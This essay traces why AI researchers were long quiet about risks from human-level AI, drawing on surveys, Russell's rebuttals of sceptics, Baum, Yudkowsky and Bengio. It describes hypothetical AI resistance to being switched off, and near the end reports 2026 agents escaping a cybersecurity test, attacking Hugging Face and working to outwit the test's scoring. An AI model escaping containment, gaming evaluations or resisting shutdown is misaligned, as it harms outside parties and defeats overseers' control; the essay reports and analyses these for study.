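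Suppose a researcher has one year to give to the problem. Her results have a 10 per cent chance of applying to the machine people eventually build if she works now, and an 80 per cent chance if she waits until the design is known. She should wait, because her year will then be eight times as useful. A worse catastrophe raises the value of early and later work in the same proportion, so high stakes do not by themselves favour starting early.

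Researchers in 2012 and 2013 disagreed about which design would lead to human-level machines. Müller and Bostrom asked them which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent, while 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks and a third chose methods that were "currently completely unknown". Anyone who used these answers to decide which kind of machine to make safe could easily have chosen the wrong one. This is the best defence of the 63 per cent who told Grace and colleagues that other work was more valuable than safety research.

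The argument for waiting until the design is clear assumes that there will then be enough time to make the machine safe before people build it. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argues for early research because there may not be. It predicts that human-level machines will arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but says that making them safe will probably take several decades of research and coordination. If that is right, researchers who wait until they know the design will start too late, even if the machine is fifty years away.

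Researchers who put off the question also need a way to tell when to take it up. Dafoe and Russell recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Most discoveries come with more warning than that. But the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within nine years, which would be too soon for anyone who planned to wait for decades.

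Unlike the researcher with one year, a field with thousands of members also does not have to choose a single date. A few people can define the problem and watch for signs that it is becoming urgent, while the rest wait until there is more to work with. Nilsson suggested roughly this to Kruel. The argument for waiting therefore justifies most researchers working on something else, but not the whole field ignoring the subject.

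### Answers to pollsters and decisions about work

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the 2016 survey on his blog Slate Star Codex, worried that researchers accepted the premises of the argument for concern without becoming concerned. He noted that half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years, about 40 per cent thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70 per cent accepted Russell's problem. Multiplying these shares, he estimated that 14 per cent accepted all three. But only 5 per cent ranked Russell's problem among the most important in the field.

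Alexander compared them to people who agree that they ought to give their spare money to the poor but do not, because it would be a lot of work and make them look weird. If he is right, some respondents who called the work less valuable may have been avoiding embarrassment. His estimate assumes, as he acknowledged, that the three opinions are independent. It also counts anyone who found Russell's argument moderately important as expecting dangerous machines. Some of the 14 per cent may also have thought the work should wait, which would make their views consistent.

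Asked how much they had thought about when human-level AI would arrive, 39 per cent of the survey's respondents said a lot or a great deal, and 33 per cent said little or very little. Many researchers had evidently thought about the timing before they were polled, but they could have done so without considering what would happen after it arrived.

Nearly half also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, though the survey's definition of that research included work on making existing programs easier to understand. About 8 per cent said that Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than others. If respondents were typical of the 1,634 authors whom Grace and colleagues invited, more than 130 people at two conferences held this view, but the researchers did not ask how many of them were working on the problem.

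## 2014 to 2020: critics say incentives distorted the field's judgment

AI researchers who ignored the consequences of human-level machines usually said that the danger was small or far away. Between 2014 and 2020, several critics argued that researchers had reached this judgment for bad reasons, such as loyalty to the field, money or fear of looking foolish. Sceptics replied that the people who warned of the danger gained money, admirers or a sense of importance by doing so.

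Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* started much of the argument in 2014. Brundage (2015) wrote in a review that long-term AI risk had until then been discussed mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books. In the same year, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk publicly expressed alarm, and researchers who had seldom had to explain their lack of concern began explaining it.

### Rutherford and the chain reaction

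In November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in a coming superintelligence to a religion in his essay *The Myth Of AI*. The website Edge published it with comments from others, including Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks suggested that superintelligence might be centuries away. Russell called his reply *Of Myths and Moonshine*, after Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. Russell concluded that an expert may call something impossible only hours before someone discovers how to do it.

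The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about his own subject, but it is weaker evidence about timing. Szilard had his idea overnight, but he had no experimental evidence that uranium could sustain a chain reaction until March 1939. The first reactor ran in December 1942, so someone who began preparing in 1933 would have had nine years. People also retell this story because Rutherford was wrong, and forget the many dismissals that turned out to be right. Russell granted that the story proved nothing about AI.

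Rutherford also had no obvious incentive to call atomic power moonshine. His mistake is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, whoever makes them, but it does not show that incentives distort them.

Russell did discuss incentives elsewhere, in the slides for a talk called *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He wrote that once a product works well enough for people to use, small improvements are worth billions. He expected commercial and military momentum to keep increasing, so he thought the problem of control would be easier the sooner researchers started on it. He also imagined an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and getting an out-of-office reply.

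### Russell's catalogue of denials

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell complained that his colleagues had put a great deal of effort into "various forms of denial" instead of serious debate. He said he had read or heard dozens of arguments that hardly deserved an answer. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so none ever will.

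He took other arguments more seriously:

| Reason not to worry | Who gave it | Russell's reply |
|---|---|---|
| People can always switch the machine off | Many AI researchers | A machine cannot achieve its objective once it is off, so a very capable one will prevent this in advance |
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired* | Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and this does not protect them from people |
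| Fear of AI comes from ignorance | Oren Etzioni | Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky all raised concerns |
| Warnings overlook the benefits | Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Nuclear accidents greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power |
| Advanced societies have a culture of safety | Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist | Such a culture consists of people who point out what could go wrong |
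| Machines will not want to survive unless someone builds that in | Yann LeCun, director of AI research at Facebook | Survival helps a machine to achieve almost any objective |
| A program clever enough to subvert society would understand the harm it caused | Brooks | It might understand the harm and have no reason to avoid it |

Several of these replies depend on the machine having a fixed objective and planning well ahead to achieve it. Russell compared switching off a superintelligent machine to beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by just putting stones on the right squares. But AlphaGo plans only within the game, and anyone could have stopped it by unplugging it. The comparison works only for a machine whose planning also takes the plug into account. LeCun and Brooks could reasonably have answered that people need not build such a machine. That would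 be a claim about what people will choose to do, however, and Russell thought the field was already aiming to build one.

Russell was most surprised by the argument that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. A 2016 report from AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford, stated that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell said that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never said this publicly before. He compared them to cancer biologists who announce that they always knew there would never be a cure. Since the report gave no evidence, he suspected the main reason was "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what its members saw as an attack.

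Tribalism may have affected how loudly some researchers expressed their doubts, but the doubts can be explained without it. In 2006, before Bostrom wrote his book, many voters at the Dartmouth anniversary conference said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The argument that surprised Russell in 2016 had probably been a common private opinion for years.

This explanation also has difficulty accounting for Kelly and Pinker. Neither was an AI researcher with a field to defend, yet both made arguments that Russell considered as poor as those of his colleagues. People often argue badly about a subject they have only recently begun to think about, which would explain the poor arguments of Kelly, Pinker and the AI researchers alike. It would also be consistent with how little attention the field had given the subject, even though Russell and Peter Norvig had raised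 it in their 1995 textbook.

### Four reasons for the missing papers

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed the risk of human extinction from AI at length. They suggested four historical reasons for this, including that computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about harm, that researchers could easily explain safety work by pointing to its smaller uses, and that the topic was associated with science fiction.

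The remaining reason is that humanity's survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is difficult for any single researcher to pursue. Working alone, a researcher can prove a theorem or improve a speech recogniser, but cannot ensure that every laboratory builds safe machines. Critch and Krueger also quote a 2007 article by Jason Matheny, who described extinction risks as market failures because an individual gets no perceptible benefit from investing in reducing them. If a researcher spends a year on the problem and succeeds, nearly all the benefit goes to other people, whereas a year on speech recognition gets her a publication, and she can respond to that incentive without deceiving anyone.

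Critch and Krueger then listed ways discussion of the subject could deteriorate. Too many false alarms could make people stop listening. Beliefs about AI could become tied to political parties, as beliefs about climate change have. Researchers could also decide that some findings were too dangerous to share. They also cited work suggesting that climate scientists may systematically understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers did the same, they would publish lower risk estimates than they privately held.

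Critch and Krueger presented these as risks for the future and did not claim to have found them among AI researchers. They wanted someone to check whether researchers felt comfortable expressing their honest views to one another and to the public. Without such a check, a reader of the published literature could not tell whether researchers were unworried or were keeping their worries to themselves.

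### Doubt as a political tool

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) considered a more deliberate kind of distortion. When scientists linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s, tobacco companies only had to persuade officials and the public that the science was unresolved, not prove that cigarettes were safe, because governments are reluctant to regulate a product while experts seem to disagree. Other industries later used the same strategy to cast doubt on research about acid rain and global warming.

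Baum defined politicised scepticism as public doubt that someone expresses to achieve anything other than a better understanding of the subject. He thought AI companies might one day use it to avoid regulation, and gave several reasons why it could work even better for them than it had for tobacco:

- The people who know most about the technology are also the people who build it. In Baum's comparison, it is as if the farmers' own crop scientists had studied whether tobacco causes cancer.
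- Nobody can test a superintelligent machine before it exists, so honest uncertainty will last a long time.
- Many computer scientists already had sincere doubts, which a company could quote without paying anyone.
- Companies such as Facebook and Google influence what the public reads.

Baum found only hints that this had begun by 2018. Nobody was paying for advertising campaigns, and much of the debate took place politely in academic journals. A survey of 45 projects to build AGI found only two that were dismissive of the risks. Some executives, including Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, had expressed doubts about superintelligence, but their motives could only be guessed at. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

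He also thought that some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, a habit he traced to the AI winters. But he recognised that they had less reason to do so in 2018, when money was plentiful and AI's value was obvious. Most of the denials that Russell collected come from these prosperous years, so fear of another winter explains them poorly, except perhaps among researchers old enough to remember the last one.

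Baum partly saw a weakness in his own theory. He noted that a company might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. If both doubt and concern can serve a company's interests, an outsider cannot infer self-interest from either. The evidence against the tobacco companies was much better because internal documents showed that they knew more than they admitted.

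### The room full of smoke

People can also stay silent about a danger when nobody is trying to mislead them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute that works on making advanced AI safe, explained how in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He relied on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room, then let smoke into it. Yudkowsky reports these results:

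| Who was in the room | What happened |
|---|---|
| One student alone | Responded 75% of the time |
| One student with two actors who pretended not to care | Responded 10% of the time |
| Three students, none of them actors | Nobody reacted in 5 of 8 groups, even when the smoke made them cough |

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the students influenced one another. If each member of a group of three had been as likely to respond as a student alone, the chance that none of them would respond was

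0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.016,

or about one in 64. In fact nobody responded in more than half of the groups. Eight groups are not many, but bad luck could hardly produce so large a difference.

Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, which occurs when people hide what they think and take everyone else's silence as sincere. Each student is uneasy but tries to look calm while glancing at the others to see how they are reacting. Because all three do this, each sees two calm people and stays seated.

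He argued that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people can leave without embarrassment when it rings. He expected no comparable signal for AGI, so researchers who waited for everyone to agree that it was time to worry might wait until it was too late.

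Yudkowsky also suggested a test for people who said it was too early to do anything. If they really planned to respond later, they should be able to say what they would do and when they would start. Otherwise, they were probably procrastinating. The researchers who met at Lake Como in 1972 would have failed this test, since they named no date or event that would prompt them to return to the subject.

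The amount of concern researchers express publicly may reveal little about how much they feel privately. Suppose two departments each have ten researchers who all privately think human-level AI could be dangerous. Each researcher will say so only after a certain number of colleagues in the department have.

| | Colleagues each researcher waits for | Researchers who end up speaking |
|---|---|---|
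| Department A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Department B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In Department A, one researcher speaks without waiting for anyone else. The researcher who needed one person to speak first then does so, followed by the one who needed two, and so on until all ten have spoken. In Department B, the first researcher speaks but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The only difference is that one person in B is slightly more cautious, but a visitor would conclude that everyone in A was worried and that B had one eccentric.

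The silence in Department B is also fragile. If the researcher who waits for nine colleagues retires and decides to speak anyway, two people have spoken. The two who were waiting for that number then speak too, and soon everyone has. To outsiders this might look like a sudden change of opinion, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

The example assumes that everyone is privately worried, which was not true of AI researchers. In the anonymous 2016 survey of machine-learning authors, only a small minority thought that working on badly specified objectives was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. The mechanism could have made a concerned minority quieter, but it could not have hidden an alarmed majority unless respondents also misled the pollsters.

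Grace (2021), who had led that survey, agreed that fear of embarrassment probably makes people less cautious about danger, but she doubted that fire alarms cure it. She described a later version of the smoke experiment in which a person surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thought concern usually grows gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking early. *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck*, her reply to Yudkowsky, pointed out that there seems to have been no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons. In the Department B example, new evidence may make everyone willing to speak after one fewer colleague has spoken, which would also end the silence.

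Grace also notes that Darley and Latané preferred a different explanation, that people who see others relaxing fail to interpret the smoke as dangerous. On Yudkowsky's account, AI researchers were worried and hid it, while on the psychologists' account they saw that their colleagues were calm and never became worried. An anonymous survey would reveal hidden worry, but researchers who had never become worried would truthfully report that they saw no danger.

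### Overpopulation on Mars

The sceptics had better arguments than the weakest ones in Russell's catalogue. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had served on the 2009 AAAI panel, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Nobody has yet landed on Mars, and settlers would learn a great deal about living there long before it became crowded, which would help them deal with the crowding. By this reasoning, anyone who worked on the problem today would mostly be guessing, and would have less time for existing problems.

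Russell replied that the right time to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while laboratories were spending heavily to make AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

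Ng's comparison assumes plenty of warning, and Russell's asteroid comparison assumes a known date and path. Neither assumption holds for AI. Russell's second comparison is better because anyone can see that the settlers will need air, whatever spaceship they use. The disagreement is then about whether controlling the machine is a similar need, which people can study in advance, or depends on details that nobody yet knows.

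In a 2017 essay on common mistakes in forecasting AI, Brooks argued that when people see a machine do one task well, they credit it with the general competence of a person who can do that task. For example, a program that labels photographs may not know what the things in them are for, as a person would. He also objected to stories in which a dangerous superintelligence suddenly appears in an otherwise unchanged world. He expected people to build less capable machines first and to learn from the trouble they caused. This argument is good if early machines fail in the same ways as later ones, but it is less reassuring if the early machines are safe only because they are weak.

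In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on his website, Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the fullest case against the believers. He first criticised their argument itself, saying that nobody can define intelligence well enough to know whether a machine could keep increasing it. In his view, the successful AI of the time came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, which left no obvious part that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself cleverer. He also said that people's abilities depend on their whole civilisation, and thought Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island.

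Cegłowski then asked why so many clever people found the idea persuasive. He imagined visitors in robes arguing that a UFO is coming. Someone who can't find the mistake in their argument may still sensibly refuse to join them, because groups like this have usually been wrong. He thought clever people were especially vulnerable because they could follow a long chain of abstract reasoning and trust the result, even when no experiment could check it. He also said the community rewarded extreme conclusions: "the more outlandish your ideas, the more credibility it gives you" among other enthusiasts.

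This warning is useful to someone who has to judge many strange claims quickly, but it would have led people to reject true ideas that sounded strange. The scientists in Cegłowski's own opening story did not reason this way. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated the answer rather than dismissing the question because it sounded mad, and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

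Cegłowski said the physicists could trust their calculation because they understood nuclear reactions, while the study of the mind was still at the stage of alchemy. If so, nobody could calculate either the danger from superintelligence or a margin of safety. The comparison supports his doubts about confident predictions of disaster much better than it supports ignoring the subject.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

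At the end of his talk, Cegłowski compared people who worried about superintelligence to physicists so preoccupied with the risk of igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. He thought the pressing questions were about surveillance, power and people who use machine learning to exploit others. Joseph Weizenbaum had raised some of the same concerns in 1976.

Lanier argued that the idea of thinking machines could benefit the companies that sell AI. Translation programs learn from millions of examples by human translators, and need new ones every day because language and current events change. If people think of the program as an intelligent being, they overlook these translators, and the company need not pay them. He compared this to a religion whose followers believe they are building pyramids for a god but actually serve an elite. He also thought the mystique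 of AI made people trust algorithms too readily. For example, he said Netflix's recommendations distracted viewers from how few films it offered.

Lanier did not think fears of a takeover corrected the problem, because they also treated the machine as a being with its own plans. He asked his readers to imagine cheap drones that kill people, and argued that society would have to control them whether terrorists or an AI system sent them. He thought talk of AI was a way to avoid this uncomfortable political problem. Russell, however, thought a machine could do harm without drones or robots, since an internet connection would be enough to influence people, who themselves change the world largely with words. Controlling drones would therefore prevent only some of the harm Russell feared.

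Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a more recent version of the complaint. It calls stories about superintelligence "very intentional political work" and objects that governments in several places have focused on speculative future systems. On this view, a company may benefit from warning about its own products, because the warning makes them sound powerful and draws attention away from the harm they already do.

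Surveillance and superintelligence can compete for researchers' limited attention, but the technical papers of the time offer little evidence that one subject had displaced the other. Almost none of the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned harm of any kind. Critics who wanted researchers to discuss either subject were complaining about the same papers.

### What a motive can prove

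Both sides in this debate attributed their opponents' beliefs to ulterior motives. The sceptics supposedly wanted to protect their field or their profits, while the people warning about AI supposedly wanted money, a substitute for religion or the admiration of their friends. Russell could have faced the same accusation, because he directed a research centre on controlling AI and had a book to sell.

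A motive can make a statement weaker evidence, because the speaker might have said the same thing whatever the facts were, but it does not make the statement false. An oil company has an interest in saying that its pipeline is safe, and the pipeline may still be safe.

Suppose an impartial expert would call advanced AI safe 90 per cent of the time if it were safe, and 30 per cent of the time, by mistake, if it were dangerous. When this expert calls it safe, the odds that it is safe should rise by a factor of

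0.90 / 0.30 = 3.

Now suppose an expert with a career to protect would call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. The factor is then only

0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125.

Ten such experts who judge independently multiply the odds by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, which is little more than the factor of 3 from one impartial expert. Agreement also counts for less when experts copy one another. Ten impartial experts who judge independently multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but if nine of them just repeat the first, all ten together multiply the odds only by 3.

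The figures are invented, but they show the limits of the argument. As the motive grows stronger, the factor falls towards 1, where we learn nothing from the expert's statement. It falls below 1 only if the expert is more likely to call AI safe when it is dangerous than when it is safe, which could happen in a deliberate cover-up but not through ordinary bias. Showing that sceptical researchers were biased therefore gives us a reason to ignore their opinion, but not to believe the opposite.

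The same reasoning applies to people who warn about AI. If their community rewards alarming conclusions with respect, as Cegłowski claimed, their agreement is weaker evidence than their numbers suggest. After allowing for incentives on both sides, a reader still has to examine the arguments about objectives, off switches and self-improvement.

Motives matter more directly for the historical question of why researchers were silent, because a motive may be the answer. To show that it is, a critic needs cases in which researchers' incentives changed, the evidence about AI did not, and researchers began to say something different. Showing that they had something to gain is not enough. The NeurIPS rule of 2020 is close to such a case for privacy and bias, since hundreds of authors wrote about these harms as soon as the conference required it. Russell, Baum and Yudkowsky offered no comparable case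 for human-level AI.

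## 2020 to 2026: the question becomes ordinary

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other well-known people signed a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the lead signatories were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the early work on modern neural networks, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other leading AI companies. Three years earlier, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed human extinction from AI at length.

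The timing of this change helps test the explanations for the earlier silence. An obstacle that disappeared years before researchers spoke up was probably not the main one, and they were evidently able to speak despite any obstacle that remains.

### Two accounts of a change of mind

Hinton left Google in the same month, at the age of 75. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also said he left so he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google. That fits the prediction that self-interest keeps researchers quiet until they leave. But by his own account he had only recently changed his estimate, so loyalty to his employer can explain perhaps a few months of his silence, not the decades before.

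In August 2023, Bengio, a professor in Montreal, posted an essay titled *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls that he started research in 1986 and treated it as pure science for most of his career. He did not think about misuse, because his results seemed so far from human abilities and the work stayed in universities. When companies began to use neural networks, he thought more about AI's effects on society, but mostly about the good it could do and about harms such as discrimination.

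In 2019 he read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before publication. He understood the argument that people might lose control of superhuman machines, and carried on as before. He gives these reasons:

- Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away.
- The programs in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.
- Society would collect large benefits from weaker systems first.
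- Future machines would probably work differently, so it was hard to design safeguards for them.

John McCarthy could have endorsed most of this list in 1972. Bengio changed his mind because of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. When GPT-4 followed in March 2023, he saw clear progress in reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental except the amount of computing power and data. McCarthy had expected people to need a theory of intelligence before they could build it, which would have given them time to prepare, but Bengio was watching machines improve without such a theory. Bengio cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

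He also credits Hinton with arguing, in a talk in Cambridge that May, that machines that reach human level will automatically go beyond it, because computers can pass what they have learned to one another far faster than people can. A person speaking conveys about 39 bits of information a second. At that rate, it would take 13 years of nonstop talking to convey the contents of a fairly small network, with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each. A connection that carries a gigabyte a second could copy the same network in two seconds. The argument is good but hardly new, since McCarthy had also expected a machine as intelligent as a person to overtake people soon afterwards. Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds about how close human-level machines were.

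### Looking the other way

Bengio thinks he had other reasons besides distance. He writes that he was "somehow looking the other way". He says most researchers want to believe that their work does good and find it painful to consider that it might do great harm, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME that the realization was like learning, after a life of acting well, that you had been building a bomb. He mentions his 20-month-old grandchild as one reason he could not go on dismissing the danger. He also admits that his new opinions may be biased. In an earlier essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like to be convinced that nobody needed to worry.

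This is an unusual kind of self-interest, because the researcher is protecting his good opinion of himself. It would affect a tenured professor as much as a student looking for a job, whether funding was plentiful or scarce, so it is consistent with a silence that lasted for decades. It is also very hard to detect, because someone who finds the reassuring arguments comforting will sincerely report that he finds them convincing.

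Bengio's history partly separates the two reasons. Russell's book gave him the argument for concern but no new evidence about timing, and he did not change course. He did so within months of ChatGPT's release, which changed the evidence about timing but not the argument. If the pain of the thought had been the main obstacle, it should have been harder to accept in 2023, when the danger seemed closer. His belief that the danger was distant therefore seems to have mattered more, and the wish for comfort may explain why he did not question that belief earlier. But he wrote his account after changing his mind, and people can misremember why they once believed something.

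### What changed before 2023

The other conditions that might have kept researchers quiet changed at different times:

| Condition | When it changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Plentiful by 2018 | Leading papers still said almost nothing about harm |
| Publication rules | NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020, then relaxed the rule in 2021 | Authors wrote mostly about near-term harms |
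| Respected people spoke up | Russell and Stephen Hawking from 2014, Hinton and Bengio in 2023 | Public argument from 2014, much wider discussion from 2023 |
| What machines could do | ChatGPT in November 2022, GPT-4 in March 2023 | Wide discussion within months |

Funding had returned years before most researchers spoke, so fear of losing it does not fully explain their silence. NeurIPS had introduced its rule on impact statements and then relaxed it, with little effect on this subject. The people who spoke in 2023 mostly bypassed the conferences. Bengio posted his essay on his own website, and the statement on extinction needed no reviewer's approval. Researchers could have done the same in 2010, so publication rules can explain gaps in the technical literature much better than they explain the lack of public discussion.

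Surveys of people who had published at the main conferences suggest that beliefs changed too. They asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Year of survey | Respondents | Typical date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
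| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), whose definitions differ somewhat from the others. The other dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The expected date moved by two years over six years, then by twelve years in a single year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Researchers answering a questionnaire had little reason to fear embarrassment, so most of the shift in dates probably reflects a change in what they believed.

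Their estimates of the danger changed much less. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and in 2019 the figure was 2 per cent. In 2023 the median was again 5 per cent, for a slightly different question about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Many researchers had thus seen some danger long before 2023 and done little about it.

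Concern for reputation is harder to rule out as an explanation, because better machines also made the subject more respectable. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a 2017 event at Asilomar with people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. He was taken aback when a woman sat down next to him and opened the conversation by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He says the academics disliked such speculation because overpromising had given their field a bad name in the AI winters, and they preferred rigorous results to predictions.

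That is useful testimony for the winter explanation because he was there, although he describes a group's attitude and does not say that he hid a worry of his own. He says the attitude has softened because AI can already do so much that researchers need to speculate very little, though academics are still somewhat more cautious than others. If he is right, ChatGPT both shortened people's forecasts and made them less risky to mention. After May 2023, anyone who had been waiting for respected colleagues to speak first could also point to Hinton and Bengio.

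### What ordinary researchers answered

The signatories of the 2023 statement may have been unusual among AI researchers. The survey taken later that year is better evidence of what other researchers thought. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, saw more than a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment.

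AI Impacts carried out the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and used 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, about a quarter of respondents answered 25 per cent or more. Seventy-two per cent wanted more research on AI safety, compared with nearly half in 2016.

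Only about one in ten of those invited to take the AI Impacts survey replied. Worried researchers may have been readier to answer, although researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates the effect self-selection can have. It put almost the same question to people who had come to an event at Harvard, and their average answer was about 50 per cent, roughly three times the researchers' average in 2023. The forecasts also remain unstable. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2042 to 2098.

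Severin Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. He asked how well they knew instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro's idea about self-preservation and resources. Russell's argument about off switches rests partly on this idea. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

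Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The two shares add up to 119 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent agreed with both. Some of them may have been thinking of nearer catastrophic risks, such as weapons. Others may have been putting the subject off, as the researchers at Lake Como had done.

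Field then gave each person one of four texts to read, including Russell's essay on Rutherford and the chain reaction and a magazine article that did not mention AGI. He found no clear difference in their effects. Only 87 people remained by then, so he could have missed a small effect, and a short text is a weak treatment. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that researchers were unconcerned merely because nobody had put the argument to them, as does the fact that Bengio had read Russell's whole book without changing course.

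### The warnings of 2026

Concern did not keep growing after 2023. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. Attention had moved to what AI would do for the economy. AI kept improving during those years, so progress alone does not determine how much people talk about danger.

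In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises an outside investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it. Their behaviour resembled that of a machine McCarthy had imagined, which learns to control whoever presses its reward button.

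In the same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More warnings followed in September:

- Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".
- Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a safety team there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that, according to Hubinger, his company does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent machine pursue what people want.
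- Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he said that nobody knew how to estimate it.
- Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the industry had to increase the capabilities of its most advanced systems more slowly, and he promised outside evaluators permanent access to his company's work on the same terms as employees. Altman agreed and made the same promise for OpenAI.

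*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) highlights another of Amodei's arguments, that safety researchers can achieve much more than they could a few years earlier because of the models they can now work with. In 2016 researchers could defend waiting by saying that nobody knew what kind of machine to make safe. If Amodei is right, the same reasoning now favours doing the work, because researchers have the machines to study.

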